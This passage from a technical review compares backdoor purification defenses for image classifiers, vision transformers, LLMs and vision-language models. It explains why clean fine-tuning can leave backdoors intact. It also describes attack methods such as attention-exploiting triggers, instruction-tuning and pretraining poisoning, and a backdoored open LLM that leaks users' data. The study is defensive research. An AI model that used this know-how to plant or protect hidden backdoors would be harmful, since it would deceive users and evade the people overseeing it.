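where $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is the fall in attack success rate and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ACC}}$ the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. Wu and Wang's ANP example, described earlier, has a rating of 0.98. A defense that changes nothing gets 0.5, and so does one that takes 70 points off both numbers. ANP had good ratings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB and a much lower one on Tiny ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues had found that ANP left about the same ASR on Tiny ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, so the drop may depend on the settings. It could also come from lost accuracy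 rather than a surviving backdoor, since the rating combines the two.

Robust accuracy also depended on the dataset. When a defense stopped an attack on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, the network almost always classified the image correctly, but on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet it often chose another wrong class. The network's limited accuracy on those two datasets is a simpler explanation than the larger number of classes, which Wu and colleagues blame. The network misclassifies more than two in five clean Tiny ImageNet images, so no defense could be expected to do much better on triggered ones.

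Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD often left a higher ASR at medium poisoning rates than at 10%. Before any defense, the network poisoned at 5% classified 99% of the trusted images correctly, compared with 92% for the one poisoned at 10%. Fine-tuning then changed the activations of the network poisoned at 5% much less. Wu and colleagues infer that a network that already fits the trusted data has little to learn from it, so training barely disturbs the backdoor. If so, plain fine-tuning should be weaker still on a large pretrained model that fits the trusted data from the start, though they didn't test this.

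### What defense papers test on

Abad and colleagues collected 181 papers from nine leading security and machine-learning conferences between 2018 and 2025, and added two older defenses that later papers often use for comparison. They report that over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but they write "on" these datasets in the introduction and "only on" them in the conclusion. A paper that used both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K would count towards the 73% under the first wording but not the second.

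The typical paper used three datasets and one to three model families, most often ResNets. Nearly 60% of the defenses work on a model after training, including purification and methods that only detect a backdoor. About 58% of the papers tested an attacker who knows about the defense. Roughly 5% reported how long the defense takes to run. Running time matters little for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but can make a defense unusable on a large model.

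These figures describe what researchers tried, not what works. A method that someone tested only on CIFAR-10 might do perfectly well on ImageNet-1K.

### NAD and I-BAU on ImageNet-1K

Abad and colleagues then ran a selection of defenses on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 (a compact convolutional network) and ViT-B/16, with five attacks at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. They also ran the defenses on models without a backdoor. The selection included only two of the purification methods described above, NAD and I-BAU.

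On ImageNet-1K, two of the five attacks failed to plant a working backdoor. Without any defense, the other three had average ASRs that varied by architecture: 80–83% for BadNets, 85–91% for Blended (a faint pattern over the whole image) and 48–68% for WaNet (a slight warping of the image).

The table shows averages over the architectures. The "no defense" row is the plain mean of the four undefended models, and the other rows leave out failed runs.

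| Defense | Clean accuracy, no backdoor: CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, no backdoor: ImageNet-1K | ASR at 5% poisoning: CIFAR-100 | ASR at 5% poisoning: ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 79.9% | 69.4% | | |
| NAD | 68.3% | 0.1% | 20.5% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 1.2% | 25.9% | 4.4% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 70.9% | 47.5% | 0.5% |

NAD was one of the better defenses on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K it reduced clean accuracy to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. I-BAU left clean accuracy between 1% and 2.1% at every poisoning rate. Its low ASR on ImageNet-1K is therefore useless, because the purified network could hardly recognize anything. I-BAU had also halved accuracy on CIFAR-100 when there was no backdoor to remove, a large loss for a defender who purifies as a precaution.

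Metasift was the only method that did well on both clean accuracy and attack success rate on ImageNet-1K, with clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80% depending on the architecture. However, it searches a poisoned training set for clean examples rather than purifying a model, so the defender needs the training data.

Metasift, the best method on ImageNet-1K, left the model with only 12.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, an easier dataset. This suggests that each method's settings matter at least as much as the difficulty of the data.

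### What could explain the collapse

NAD's attack success rates on ImageNet-1K look like the result of a numerical failure. Abad and colleagues report 42.9% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and 50.0% at every other rate, including zero, where the model had no backdoor. Averages like 50.0% and 42.9%, which is three sevenths, arise when every run has a success rate of either 0% or 100%. This happens if a damaged network assigns all images to one class.

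If a network always predicted one arbitrary class out of 1,000, though, that class would almost never be the attacker's target, and here it seems to have been the target about half the time. Training may have diverged until the network's outputs were no longer valid numbers. Common software then returns the first class in the list, which is also a popular choice of target. This is a guess from the averages. If so, the learning rate was probably too high for these networks, and a lower one might have prevented the collapse.

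The experimental setup makes that plausible. Abad and colleagues ran each defense with the default hyperparameters from its published code, which they considered the only fair and realistic choice. They acknowledge that this "may (and probably did)" lead them to underestimate several defenses. There is other evidence that NAD needs tuning. In BackdoorBench's tests on CIFAR-10, too much weight on NAD's distillation penalty greatly reduced accuracy, while too little left the Blended backdoor in place. NAD also collapsed in Zeng and colleagues' run on traffic signs.

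I-BAU's poor results are harder to explain this way. In the same BackdoorBench tests, changing its main setting made little difference, although those tests used only CIFAR-10. I-BAU also retained a little accuracy on ImageNet-1K, which makes a complete numerical breakdown less likely.

Default settings are still a realistic test of whether a defender who doesn't know the trigger can run published code on a new model. Such a defender can't tune against the ASR, but they can measure clean accuracy on held-out trusted images, and anyone who did would notice a fall to 0.1% and try a lower learning rate. The ImageNet-1K results therefore show that the published recipes don't transfer unchanged, but leave open how well NAD or I-BAU would work after sensible tuning.

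The design also can't separate the possible causes, because going from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet-1K changes the number of classes, the image size, the amount of training data and the set of working attacks all at once. The number of trusted images per class may be another factor, as it seems to have been in Zheng and colleagues' tests on Tiny ImageNet.

Models purified with NAD or I-BAU lost most of their clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K whatever their architecture, so attention can't be the main cause of the failure. Model size can't be either, because the methods failed on both DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. In their usual ImageNet versions, DenseNet-121 has about 8 million parameters and VGG-19 has about 144 million, considerably more than ViT-B/16.

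Some defenses didn't finish on ImageNet-1K within 10 hours, or in some cases 24, and others needed more than 300 GB of memory. A blank cell in the results means that a method exceeded the researchers' compute budget, so it is no evidence of whether the backdoor would have survived. Missing runs also distort the averages, because a defense's mean covers only the settings in which it finished.

Single runs are also noisy. Abad and colleagues repeated one setting ten times, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and BadNets at a 0.5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the ASR of more than half of them varied a lot. Noise could easily explain a gap of ten or twenty points in ASR between a ResNet and a transformer, though not a drop to 0.1% accuracy on every architecture.

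### Were the transformers pretrained?

Abad and colleagues don't say whether their ViT-B/16 started from pretrained weights, which matters because people mostly download pretrained models. Their undefended ViT-B/16 reached 91.09% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.87% for ResNet-18. Vision transformers need a lot of data, and one trained from random weights on 50,000 small images normally does worse than a ResNet, so the 14-point lead almost certainly comes from pretraining.

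The computing time also suggests that the ViT-B/16 was not trained from random weights. The 2,798 successful runs took a little over 170 days in total, or about an hour and a half each, and training a ViT-B/16 from scratch on ImageNet-1K would take a single GPU far longer than that. The transformer in BackdoorBench was probably pretrained too, since it reached 84.59% on CIFAR-100, compared with 70.97% for the ResNet-18 variant.

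Both benchmarks appear to have planted their transformer backdoors by fine-tuning clean pretrained weights on poisoned data. If so, they don't show how well purification would work against a backdoor that the model learned during pretraining.

Comparing convolutional networks with vision transformers can also change architecture and training history together. Abad and colleagues found that ViT-B/16 was the weakest of the four architectures for many defenses on CIFAR-100. For example, Trap and Replace, a training-time defense, cut the ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on the transformer. They attribute this to the defenses being tuned for convolutional networks. But the ResNet's 76.87% accuracy is ordinary for a network trained from scratch, so the convolutional networks may not have been pretrained, and the difference could come from pretraining instead of attention. Running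 the same defenses on a pretrained ResNet-18 would help separate the two.

### How attention affects a backdoor

A vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a vector called a token. For an image 224 pixels square and patches 16 pixels wide, that makes 196 patch tokens. Each token then produces three further vectors, called a query, a key and a value. Stacking these into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and writing $d$ for the length of a key, the attention operation is

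$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ scores how well each token's query matches every token's key. The softmax turns those scores into positive weights that add up to one for each query, and the token's new vector is the weighted average of the values.

In self-attention, any token can draw on any other in a single layer, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighborhood. The attention weights also depend on the image, so a patch whose key strongly matches a query can take most of the weight, and a small trigger can dominate the output. A square trigger 30 pixels wide covers less than 2% of the image and touches at most nine of the 196 patches, but those tokens may be enough to dominate the output.

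The most direct test of this is in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, where Subramanya, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of ImageNet (600 images) with BadNets, WaNet and the Hidden Trigger attack. In the Hidden Trigger attack, the poisoned images keep their correct labels and the trigger never appears in the training data. Averaged over the three attacks, the attack success rate was 57.6% for ViT-Base (a standard vision transformer), 59.9% for CaiT (a deeper transformer), and between 39.8% and 43.6% for three convolutional networks. ResMLP had the lowest rate, 26.0%. Like the transformers, it works on image patches, but it mixes them with fixed weights instead of attention.

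Because these networks differ in many ways, Subramanya and colleagues also tested the effect of attention on its own. They trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet twice, once normally and once with its attention layers replaced by ResMLP's fixed mixing layers. Without attention, the average ASR fell from 50.9% to 37.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.19% to 72.65%. They argue that a few tokens can't dominate when the mixing weights don't depend on the image. The lower accuracy might also explain some of the drop in ASR, because a weaker network might be worse at learning the trigger. But ResNet-18, which is less accurate than either version, had a higher average ASR than the one without attention.

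The main limitation is that Subramanya and colleagues trained only the final linear layer on the poisoned data, with the rest of each network frozen. The experiment therefore measures how clearly a clean network's features already reveal the trigger, not how deeply a backdoor becomes embedded in a transformer when all the weights are trained. These models would be easy to purify because the backdoor exists only in the final layer, which the defender could replace.

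Transformers don't look unusually vulnerable when attackers use more poison. Abad and colleagues used poisoning rates ten to 400 times higher than Subramanya and colleagues did, and BadNets had an average ASR of 79.85% on ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1K, compared with 79.66% to 83.28% on the convolutional networks. WaNet did slightly worse on the transformer than on any of the convolutional networks. The extra vulnerability that Subramanya and colleagues found may exist only when poison is very scarce, or only when the attacker trains just the final layer.

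### Where transformers are easier to defend

The same concentration of attention can reveal where the trigger is. Subramanya and colleagues used the network's attention weights and gradients to map the image regions that most influenced its decision, then covered the strongest region with a block and classified the image again. For the convolutional networks, they used a comparable method based on the last layer's activations. The table shows the results against the Hidden Trigger attack.

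| Network | ASR before blocking | ASR after blocking | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.59% | 58.95% |
| ResNet-18 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.67% | 55.37% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.94% | 63.53% |
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.04% | 76.94% |
| CaiT | 81.6% | 31.0% | 81.72% | 74.20% |
| PatchConv | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.26% | 76.00% |

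Blocking also worked on PatchConv, a convolutional network with one attention layer near the end. On the three ordinary convolutional networks, the map mostly did not highlight the trigger, so blocking lowered accuracy by more than ten points and barely changed the ASR. Blocking worked best when the block was the same size as the trigger, but it helped at every size tested, from 10 to 70 pixels wide.

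Patch tokens also let a transformer train on incomplete images. When Subramanya and colleagues left out the most influential tokens during training, the ASR of ViT-Base was 42.0% before blocking and 8.0% after. This defense requires control over training, which the user of a downloaded checkpoint doesn't have.

Blocking is much less effective against a trigger that isn't confined to one part of the image. WaNet warps the entire image, and blocking reduced its ASR on ViT-Base only from 41.8% to 36.0%. Covering a random region reduced it to 39.6%.

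None of this changes the model's weights, so it isn't purification, but it could help with purification. A defender who can find the trigger on incoming images might collect examples of it and retrain the model to ignore it, which is much easier than removing an unknown backdoor. That would only work once an attacker had started using the trigger, and Subramanya and colleagues didn't try it.

Doan and colleagues proposed another defense for transformers, which processes the patches of each image. According to *MEGATRON* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024), it relies on the observation that altering the patches before the model adds position information affects clean accuracy and attack success rate differently. Convolutional networks have no equivalent step, so this is a second way the patch structure helps the defender.

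Attackers can exploit the structure too. Gong and colleagues designed a trigger for attention and tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. The poisoned images were correctly labelled, and the victim model was usually DeiT, a vision transformer trained with a more data-efficient recipe. The attack had an ASR of about 96% on all four datasets, while the same attack with a random trigger reached 42% to 52%. WaNet, which its designers tested on convolutional networks, reached 5% to 20% on the same transformers.

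So how vulnerable a transformer looks depends a great deal on whether the attack was made for transformers. Likewise, a purification method that removes a BadNets patch from a transformer may still fail against a trigger that exploits attention.

Gong and colleagues also report that their attack evades five defenses, including the blocking method and patch processing, better than earlier attacks do. Four of the five screen images instead of editing weights, so the comparison is weak evidence about purification. All four datasets are also small. Still, the comparison suggests that defenders may lose the advantage they get from attention maps once attackers design triggers with those maps in mind.

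## Does overparameterization explain the failures?

Overparameterization alone can't explain why large models behave differently from small ones. If a network needs only some of its parameters for ordinary performance, a backdoor can occupy the rest, and fine-tuning on clean data won't disturb it. This argument holds in simple models, but it applies equally to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

### What overparameterization means

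A model is overparameterized when it has enough parameters to fit its training data in many different ways, so overparameterization depends on the data as well as the model. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or about 220 parameters per image. Souly and colleagues trained their language models on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed amount of computation. A language model has to predict each token, so by this count their 13-billion-parameter model is far less overparameterized than the small classifier. The comparison is crude because a token and an image label carry different amounts of information, but a bigger model clearly isn't always more overparameterized.

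The ResNet-18 has 22,000 parameters per image if the defender has 500 trusted images and we count those instead of the training images. By this standard, almost any network people use is overparameterized.

Depth, the number of layers, is separate from parameter count. DenseNet-121 has many more layers than VGG-19 but only about one-eighteenth of the parameters.

Effective capacity is the range of functions that training can reach, given the learning rate, the length of training and any limits on the weights. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in effective capacity, as *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) shows for linear classifiers. If nothing limits the weights, a classifier with enough of them can fit the clean and poisoned examples perfectly. But if the learner limits the overall size of the weights, and the trigger is small compared with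 the gap between the two classes, no allowed classifier can fit both sets of examples with a safe margin. The training loss then stays above zero, which is a sign that something is wrong with the data.

### The argument and a linear example

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model has spare capacity, so training can store the backdoor beside the clean function without changing it.
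2. Clean data produces no gradient on the weights that store the backdoor.
3. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore leaves the backdoor in place.

Manoj and Blum formalize spare capacity as "memorization capacity", the largest number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a classifier can label arbitrarily while still classifying ordinary data correctly. For a linear classifier with $d$ weights whose clean inputs lie in only $s$ dimensions, this number is at least $d-s$. An attacker can plant a backdoor exactly when the capacity for the available triggers is at least one. The capacity is zero, for example, for linear classifiers through the origin when the clean data fills a solid region in all $d$ dimensions. If $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, a random direction works as a trigger, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the clean data looks like. These theorems don't cover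 removing a backdoor.

A model with three weights shows why removal can fail. Suppose it computes $w\cdot x$ with $w=(1,1,5)$ and chooses a class by the sign of the result. Clean inputs always have zero as their third coordinate, and the trigger sets that coordinate to 1. The model outputs $-2$ for the clean input $(-1,-1,0)$ and $+3$ for the triggered input $(-1,-1,1)$, so the trigger flips the class. For any loss $\ell$ that depends on the model's output, the gradient from one input is

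$$\nabla_w \ell = \ell'(w\cdot x)\,x$$

The third component of this gradient is $\ell'(w\cdot x)$ times zero for every clean input, so it stays zero even with more clean data or a higher learning rate.

Only weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, changes the third weight. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, the third weight after $T$ steps is $5(1-\eta\lambda)^T$. The values in the table are calculated on the assumption that the clean data holds the first two weights at 1.

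| $\eta\lambda$ | Factor after 10,000 steps | Third weight | Output for $(-1,-1,1)$ | Steps until the trigger stops flipping this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.61 | 3.03 | +1.03 | about 18,300 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 4.95 | +2.95 | about 916,000 |

The larger value comes from the learning rate of 0.1 and decay of 0.0005 that Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used to train a small CIFAR-10 network in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. The smaller one comes from a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.01, ordinary settings for fine-tuning a transformer. Purification runs are also usually much shorter than 10,000 steps. Min and colleagues ran Feature Shift Tuning for ten epochs on 1,000 trusted images in batches of 128, which is about 80 steps, and weight decay has almost no effect in that time.

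One trusted input with a nonzero third coordinate changes the result. Suppose the defender adds $(-1,-1,1)$ with its correct output, $-2$. The model outputs 3, so the error is 5, and with half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is $(-5,-5,5)$. A training step lowers the third weight. It also raises the other two, but training on the ordinary clean inputs brings them back down. Only the weights $(1,1,0)$ fit all the inputs.

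The added input doesn't have to contain the full trigger. For $(1,0,0.1)$, with a correct output of 1, the model outputs 1.5 and the gradient on the third weight is 0.05, a hundred times smaller than before but not zero. So clean data that overlaps slightly with the trigger's direction can remove the backdoor, given enough training.

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, and that larger learning rates speed this up. A strongly convex loss curves upward in every direction, so changing any weight affects it. The theorem doesn't apply to the example because the clean loss there is flat along the third weight. Adding weight decay makes the loss strongly convex, and the backdoor then fades, but only at a rate set by the decay.

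### How many directions the trusted data reaches

The example generalizes to any linear layer, including the ones inside a transformer. If the layer receives $n$ input vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output for $x_i$, the gradient of its weight matrix is

$$G=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i x_i^\top$$

Every row of $G$ is a linear combination of the $n$ input vectors, so plain gradient descent can change the layer's behavior along at most $n$ input directions. It cannot change how the layer responds to a trigger direction perpendicular to all of them.

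This limit can matter in a small classifier. The final layer of a ResNet-18 receives 512 numbers per image, so retraining only that layer on 500 images leaves its weights unchanged along at least 12 directions.

A transformer is much easier to cover by this count because every token supplies a vector. Each of ViT-B/16's 196 patch tokens is a vector of 768 numbers, so four images could in principle reach every direction. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a single text of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, could in principle do the same. If only the number of directions mattered, large transformers should be easier to purify than small classifiers.

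But $n$ is only an upper limit. Token vectors tend to lie mostly along a few directions, and the gradient can be tiny along the others, as it was for the input with 0.1 in its third coordinate. Fine-tuning can also exceed this limit in practice. Updating the lower layers changes the vectors that reach the layer above, and optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight separately, so their steps can leave the span of the inputs.

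### Does clean data leave real backdoors alone?

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) describes fine-tuning image classifiers that carried four different backdoors, which tests something close to this premise. The fine-tuning used all the available clean samples, so a shortage of data couldn't cause a failure. Training on the clean loss alone kept the weights in a region where the backdoor still worked. Moving the weights further from their starting point lowered the attack success rate (ASR) without much loss of clean performance. One would expect this if the clean loss is nearly flat in some directions that affect the backdoor.

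*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for language models. The attacker publishes a backdoored model, a user fine-tunes it on private data, and a special instruction then makes it reveal that data. One to ten epochs of the user's fine-tuning didn't weaken the backdoor. The paper's explanation is that the special instruction looks nothing like the user's instructions, so training on those hardly affects the response to it. However, the paper measures success by how closely the extracted text matches the private data. Longer fine-tuning makes a model memorize that data better, which would raise the score even if the backdoor were slowly weakening.

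Other backdoors fade under the same kind of training. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), the attacker publishes a backdoored classifier for German traffic signs, and the user fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of Belgian signs. A BadNets backdoor faded slowly, and a backdoor that the attacker had written directly into the weights was gone after one epoch. A third backdoor, built into the network's structure, stayed. So clean data must have produced some gradient on the first two, and the size of that gradient evidently depended on how the attacker had planted them.

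### Small classifiers also have spare capacity

The main objection to the argument is that the small classifiers on which purification often works are overparameterized too. A ResNet-18 can fit 50,000 images in an enormous number of ways, and a defender's 500 trusted images constrain it very little. Yet, as described earlier, plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 worked at high poisoning rates and mostly failed at low ones, even though the network's size stayed the same. Min and colleagues found the same pattern on DenseNet-161 and on ResNet-50, which has about twice as many parameters as ResNet-18. If spare capacity made backdoors permanent, fine-tuning should have failed at every poisoning rate.

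A backdoor also needs very little capacity. Zhu and colleagues attached a two-layer side branch to a small CIFAR-10 network and trained both together on poisoned data. Early in training, the side branch had a higher ASR and a lower clean accuracy than the main network. With extra loss terms that pushed the two apart, the side branch reached an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of around 10%, which is random guessing. If two layers can hold a whole backdoor, a ResNet-18 already has enough capacity for one, and the extra capacity of a larger model shouldn't matter much.

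Min and colleagues' tests on a pretrained Swin transformer support the same conclusion. The table shows the ASR averaged over the nine settings (three attacks at three poisoning rates) that they ran on both networks. FT+SAM fine-tunes the network toward weights whose neighbors also have a low loss, and NGF adjusts the fine-tuning steps to the curvature of the loss. FT-init replaces the final layer with a new, random one and then fine-tunes the whole network.

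| Method | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Pretrained Swin on Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| FT+SAM | 17.9% | 58.5% |
| NGF | 7.9% | 45.4% |
| FT-init | 39.9% | 1.9% |

FT+SAM and NGF did much worse on the transformer, while FT-init did much better. FT-init reduced the transformer's clean accuracy from 85.2% to 80.4%, but FT+SAM and NGF also reduced it by four to seven points. A general rule that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models can't explain why the methods changed in opposite directions. The comparison also changes the dataset, the number of trusted images and the training history, so it can't show the cause.

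Training history is a plausible explanation. Zhu and colleagues poisoned two ResNet-18 networks with BadNets on CIFAR-10. The networks had the same number of parameters, but one started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and the other from random weights. In the pretrained network, the features of the poisoned images formed a fairly isolated group, while in the other they were mixed with those of clean images. The evidence is only a two-dimensional projection, but this separation would explain why replacing the final layer worked so well on Swin, where the attacker had also started from pretrained weights.

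### Model size and planting a backdoor

Several studies have compared models of different sizes within one family, but most measured how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested Tk-Instruct models, which are trained to follow written instructions, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many triggered inputs as the smallest one. Larger models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate.

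*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found the same trend on average across several model families. After five epochs, it was statistically significant for two of the poisoned datasets, one about harmful questions and one that made the model's opinions more negative or positive. In Google's Gemma-2 family, larger models probably learned the poisoned behavior less readily, so even for planting, the effect of size seems to vary by family.

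Souly and colleagues' study of pretraining poisoning comes closest to testing overparameterization itself. In their main comparison, they kept the ratio of data to parameters fixed and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, which varied the ratio from about 10 to about 40 tokens per parameter. The attack was about equally effective at both ends of that range. A fourfold change is modest, but they found no sign that more overparameterized models were easier to backdoor.

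Similarly, in Manoj and Blum's theorem, the attacker's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. The number that guarantees success grows with the complexity of the classifier, but an attacker may need far fewer in practice.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned three vision transformers on ImageNet-1K poisoned with BadNets. The models had their usual parameter counts.

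| Model | Parameters | ASR at 1% poisoning | ASR at 10% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 (tiny) | about 6 million | 0.19% | 97.89% |
| ViT-S/16 (small) | about 22 million | 0.15% | 98.12% |
| ViT-B/16 (base) | about 86 million | 97.02% | 97.27% |

At the lower rate, only the largest model learned the backdoor, and at the higher rate, model size made no difference. Three sizes and two rates are too few to locate the threshold. Zhu and colleagues' defense, which keeps the model from learning the backdoor during training, brought the ASR of all three below 1.3% at both rates. It can't repair a finished checkpoint, so its results are weak evidence about purification.

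### Model size and removing a backdoor

None of this implies that larger models are harder to purify. A model that picks up a rare pattern from a few examples might also unlearn it from a few examples, or it might keep the pattern because it has learned to separate triggered inputs sharply from everything else. Finding out which happens requires an experiment that tries to remove backdoors from models of different sizes.

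*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* includes a small comparison of model sizes. After fine-tuning on clean data, a BadNets-style backdoor (BadNet-CE) had a persistence of up to 91% in the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters but only 4% in the one with 1.5 billion. With BadEdit, an attack that edits the weights directly, persistence instead increased with size, although the attack success rate was only 48–54%. The effect of size therefore depended on how the attacker planted the backdoor, and all the models were small by current standards.

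A different kind of clean-up worked at all three model sizes tested in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). The researchers planted a backdoor while fine-tuning the models on instructions and refusals, then applied DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After DPO on clean pairs, answers to prompts with and without the trigger had overlapping scores at every size, so the trigger no longer made a visible difference. The clean pairs came from a dataset about harmless behavior, and the backdoor affected how the model handled harmful requests. The clean data was probably close enough to the backdoor to produce a useful gradient on it, like the trusted input with a nonzero third coordinate.

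Hubinger and colleagues' opposite finding, mentioned earlier, came from a different training procedure, so the disagreement may not be about size at all.

Souly and colleagues measured how a backdoor fades in a single model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. They trained it on five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then continued on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took many more steps than the last. If weight decay was negligible, the clean text must have produced some gradient on the backdoor, though it weakened the backdoor slowly.

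They also report that their pretraining backdoors didn't survive later instruction training. In Zhang and colleagues' *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), according to Souly and colleagues' summary, the gibberish backdoors mentioned earlier survived later training, but backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Both kinds of backdoor were in models of the same sizes, so the number of parameters can't explain the difference.

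## Where a backdoor is stored: neurons, directions and layers

Parameter count doesn't explain which backdoors survive purification, and another proposed cause, distributed storage, may not either. If a large model spreads a backdoor across many neurons, pruning a small set of them can't remove it. But a backdoor can involve thousands of neurons and still amount to one simple change in the weights, which a defender can undo in a single step. Experiments on vision-language models suggest that many backdoors added by fine-tuning are like this, though backdoors learned during pretraining may be different.

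### Few neurons, few directions or many directions

A layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a matrix $W$, and each row of $W$ holds the weights of one neuron. When an attacker fine-tunes a clean model on poisoned data, the matrix changes from $W_{\text{pre}}$ to $W_{\text{pre}}+\Delta W$. The simplest update has rank one, meaning that it is the product of two vectors:

$$\Delta W = u\,v^\top$$

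Here $v$ is a unit vector in the layer's input space, and $u$ has one entry per neuron. The update adds $u_i\,(v\cdot x)$ to the output of neuron $i$, so all the neurons respond to the same input direction, with different strengths.

Suppose the layer has 1,000 neurons and the next layer adds up their outputs. Let $v\cdot x$ be 1 for inputs with the trigger and 0 for all others, and let every $u_i$ be 0.01. The trigger then raises the total by 10. If the defender prunes any 100 neurons, the trigger still raises it by 9, or 90% of the original effect. The attack success rate (ASR) may not fall at all, because the model only needs enough of a push for the attacker's output to beat the alternatives. A projection instead removes the part of the update that lies along $v$, from every neuron at once:

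$$W_{\text{pre}} + \Delta W - \Delta W\,v v^\top = W_{\text{pre}} + u v^\top - u\,(v^\top v)\,v^\top = W_{\text{pre}}$$

The backdoor is gone and the clean weights are intact.

Suppose instead that five neurons have $u_i=2$ and the other 995 have zero. The trigger again raises the total by 10, but pruning those five neurons removes the backdoor. Pruning 100 of the others has no effect on it, so pruning works only if it targets the right neurons. The projection also works here, because the update still has rank one. A change confined to five neurons involves at most five directions, so a backdoor in few neurons is always in few directions, but a backdoor in few directions can be spread across many neurons.

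The hardest case is an update that involves all 1,000 neurons and 500 perpendicular input directions, where each direction adds 0.02 to a total of 10. Removing ten directions leaves 9.8.

| Where the update lies | Effect left after pruning 100 neurons | Effect left after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 neurons, 1 direction | 0% if the 100 include the right five, 100% if they include none | 0% after removing 1 direction |
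| 1,000 neurons, 1 direction | 90% | 0% after removing 1 direction |
| 1,000 neurons, 500 directions | 90% | 98% after removing 10 directions |

If every triggered input reached the layer as the same vector, a defender who knew that vector could remove the layer's response to it, however many directions the update had. In purification the defender does not know the trigger and can only look for directions that stand out in the weights. Projection also requires $\Delta W$, so the defender needs the clean weights that the attacker started from.

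### How OrthoPurify finds the directions

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which describe images and answer questions about them. Each model combines an image encoder, a language model and a small adapter that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can take as input. Users often fine-tune only the adapter, so the simulated attacker did the same, using 3,000 examples, each with an image, a question and an answer. Between 10% and 30% of these examples had a trigger in the image and the phrase "you have been hacked lol" in the answer.

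Their method, OrthoPurify, handles each weight matrix of the adapter separately:

1. Subtract the public pretrained weights from the suspect ones to get $\Delta W_{\text{bd}}$. A singular value decomposition then sorts the input directions by how much of the update lies along them. The ten strongest become the columns of $V_{\text{bd}}$.
2. Fine-tune the pretrained weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples, and extract the ten strongest directions $V_{\text{pb}}$ of this update in the same way. Yang and colleagues call the result a pseudo-benign model.
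3. Compute the principal angles $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_{10}$ between the two sets of directions:

$$V_{\text{bd}}^\top V_{\text{pb}} = P\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_{10})\,Q^\top$$

4. Collect the directions whose angle exceeds 50° in $D = V_{\text{bd}}P_{\mathcal I}$, where $\mathcal I$ lists the matching columns of $P$, and project them out:

$$W_{\text{pur}} = W_{\text{bd}} - \Delta W_{\text{bd}}\,D D^\top$$

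Principal angles measure how far two subspaces diverge. The floor of a room and one of its walls, for example, both contain the line where they meet, so their first principal angle is 0°. The second is 90°, because the floor also extends perpendicular to the wall. If the floor represents the backdoored update and the wall represents the clean one, OrthoPurify removes the perpendicular direction and keeps the shared line.

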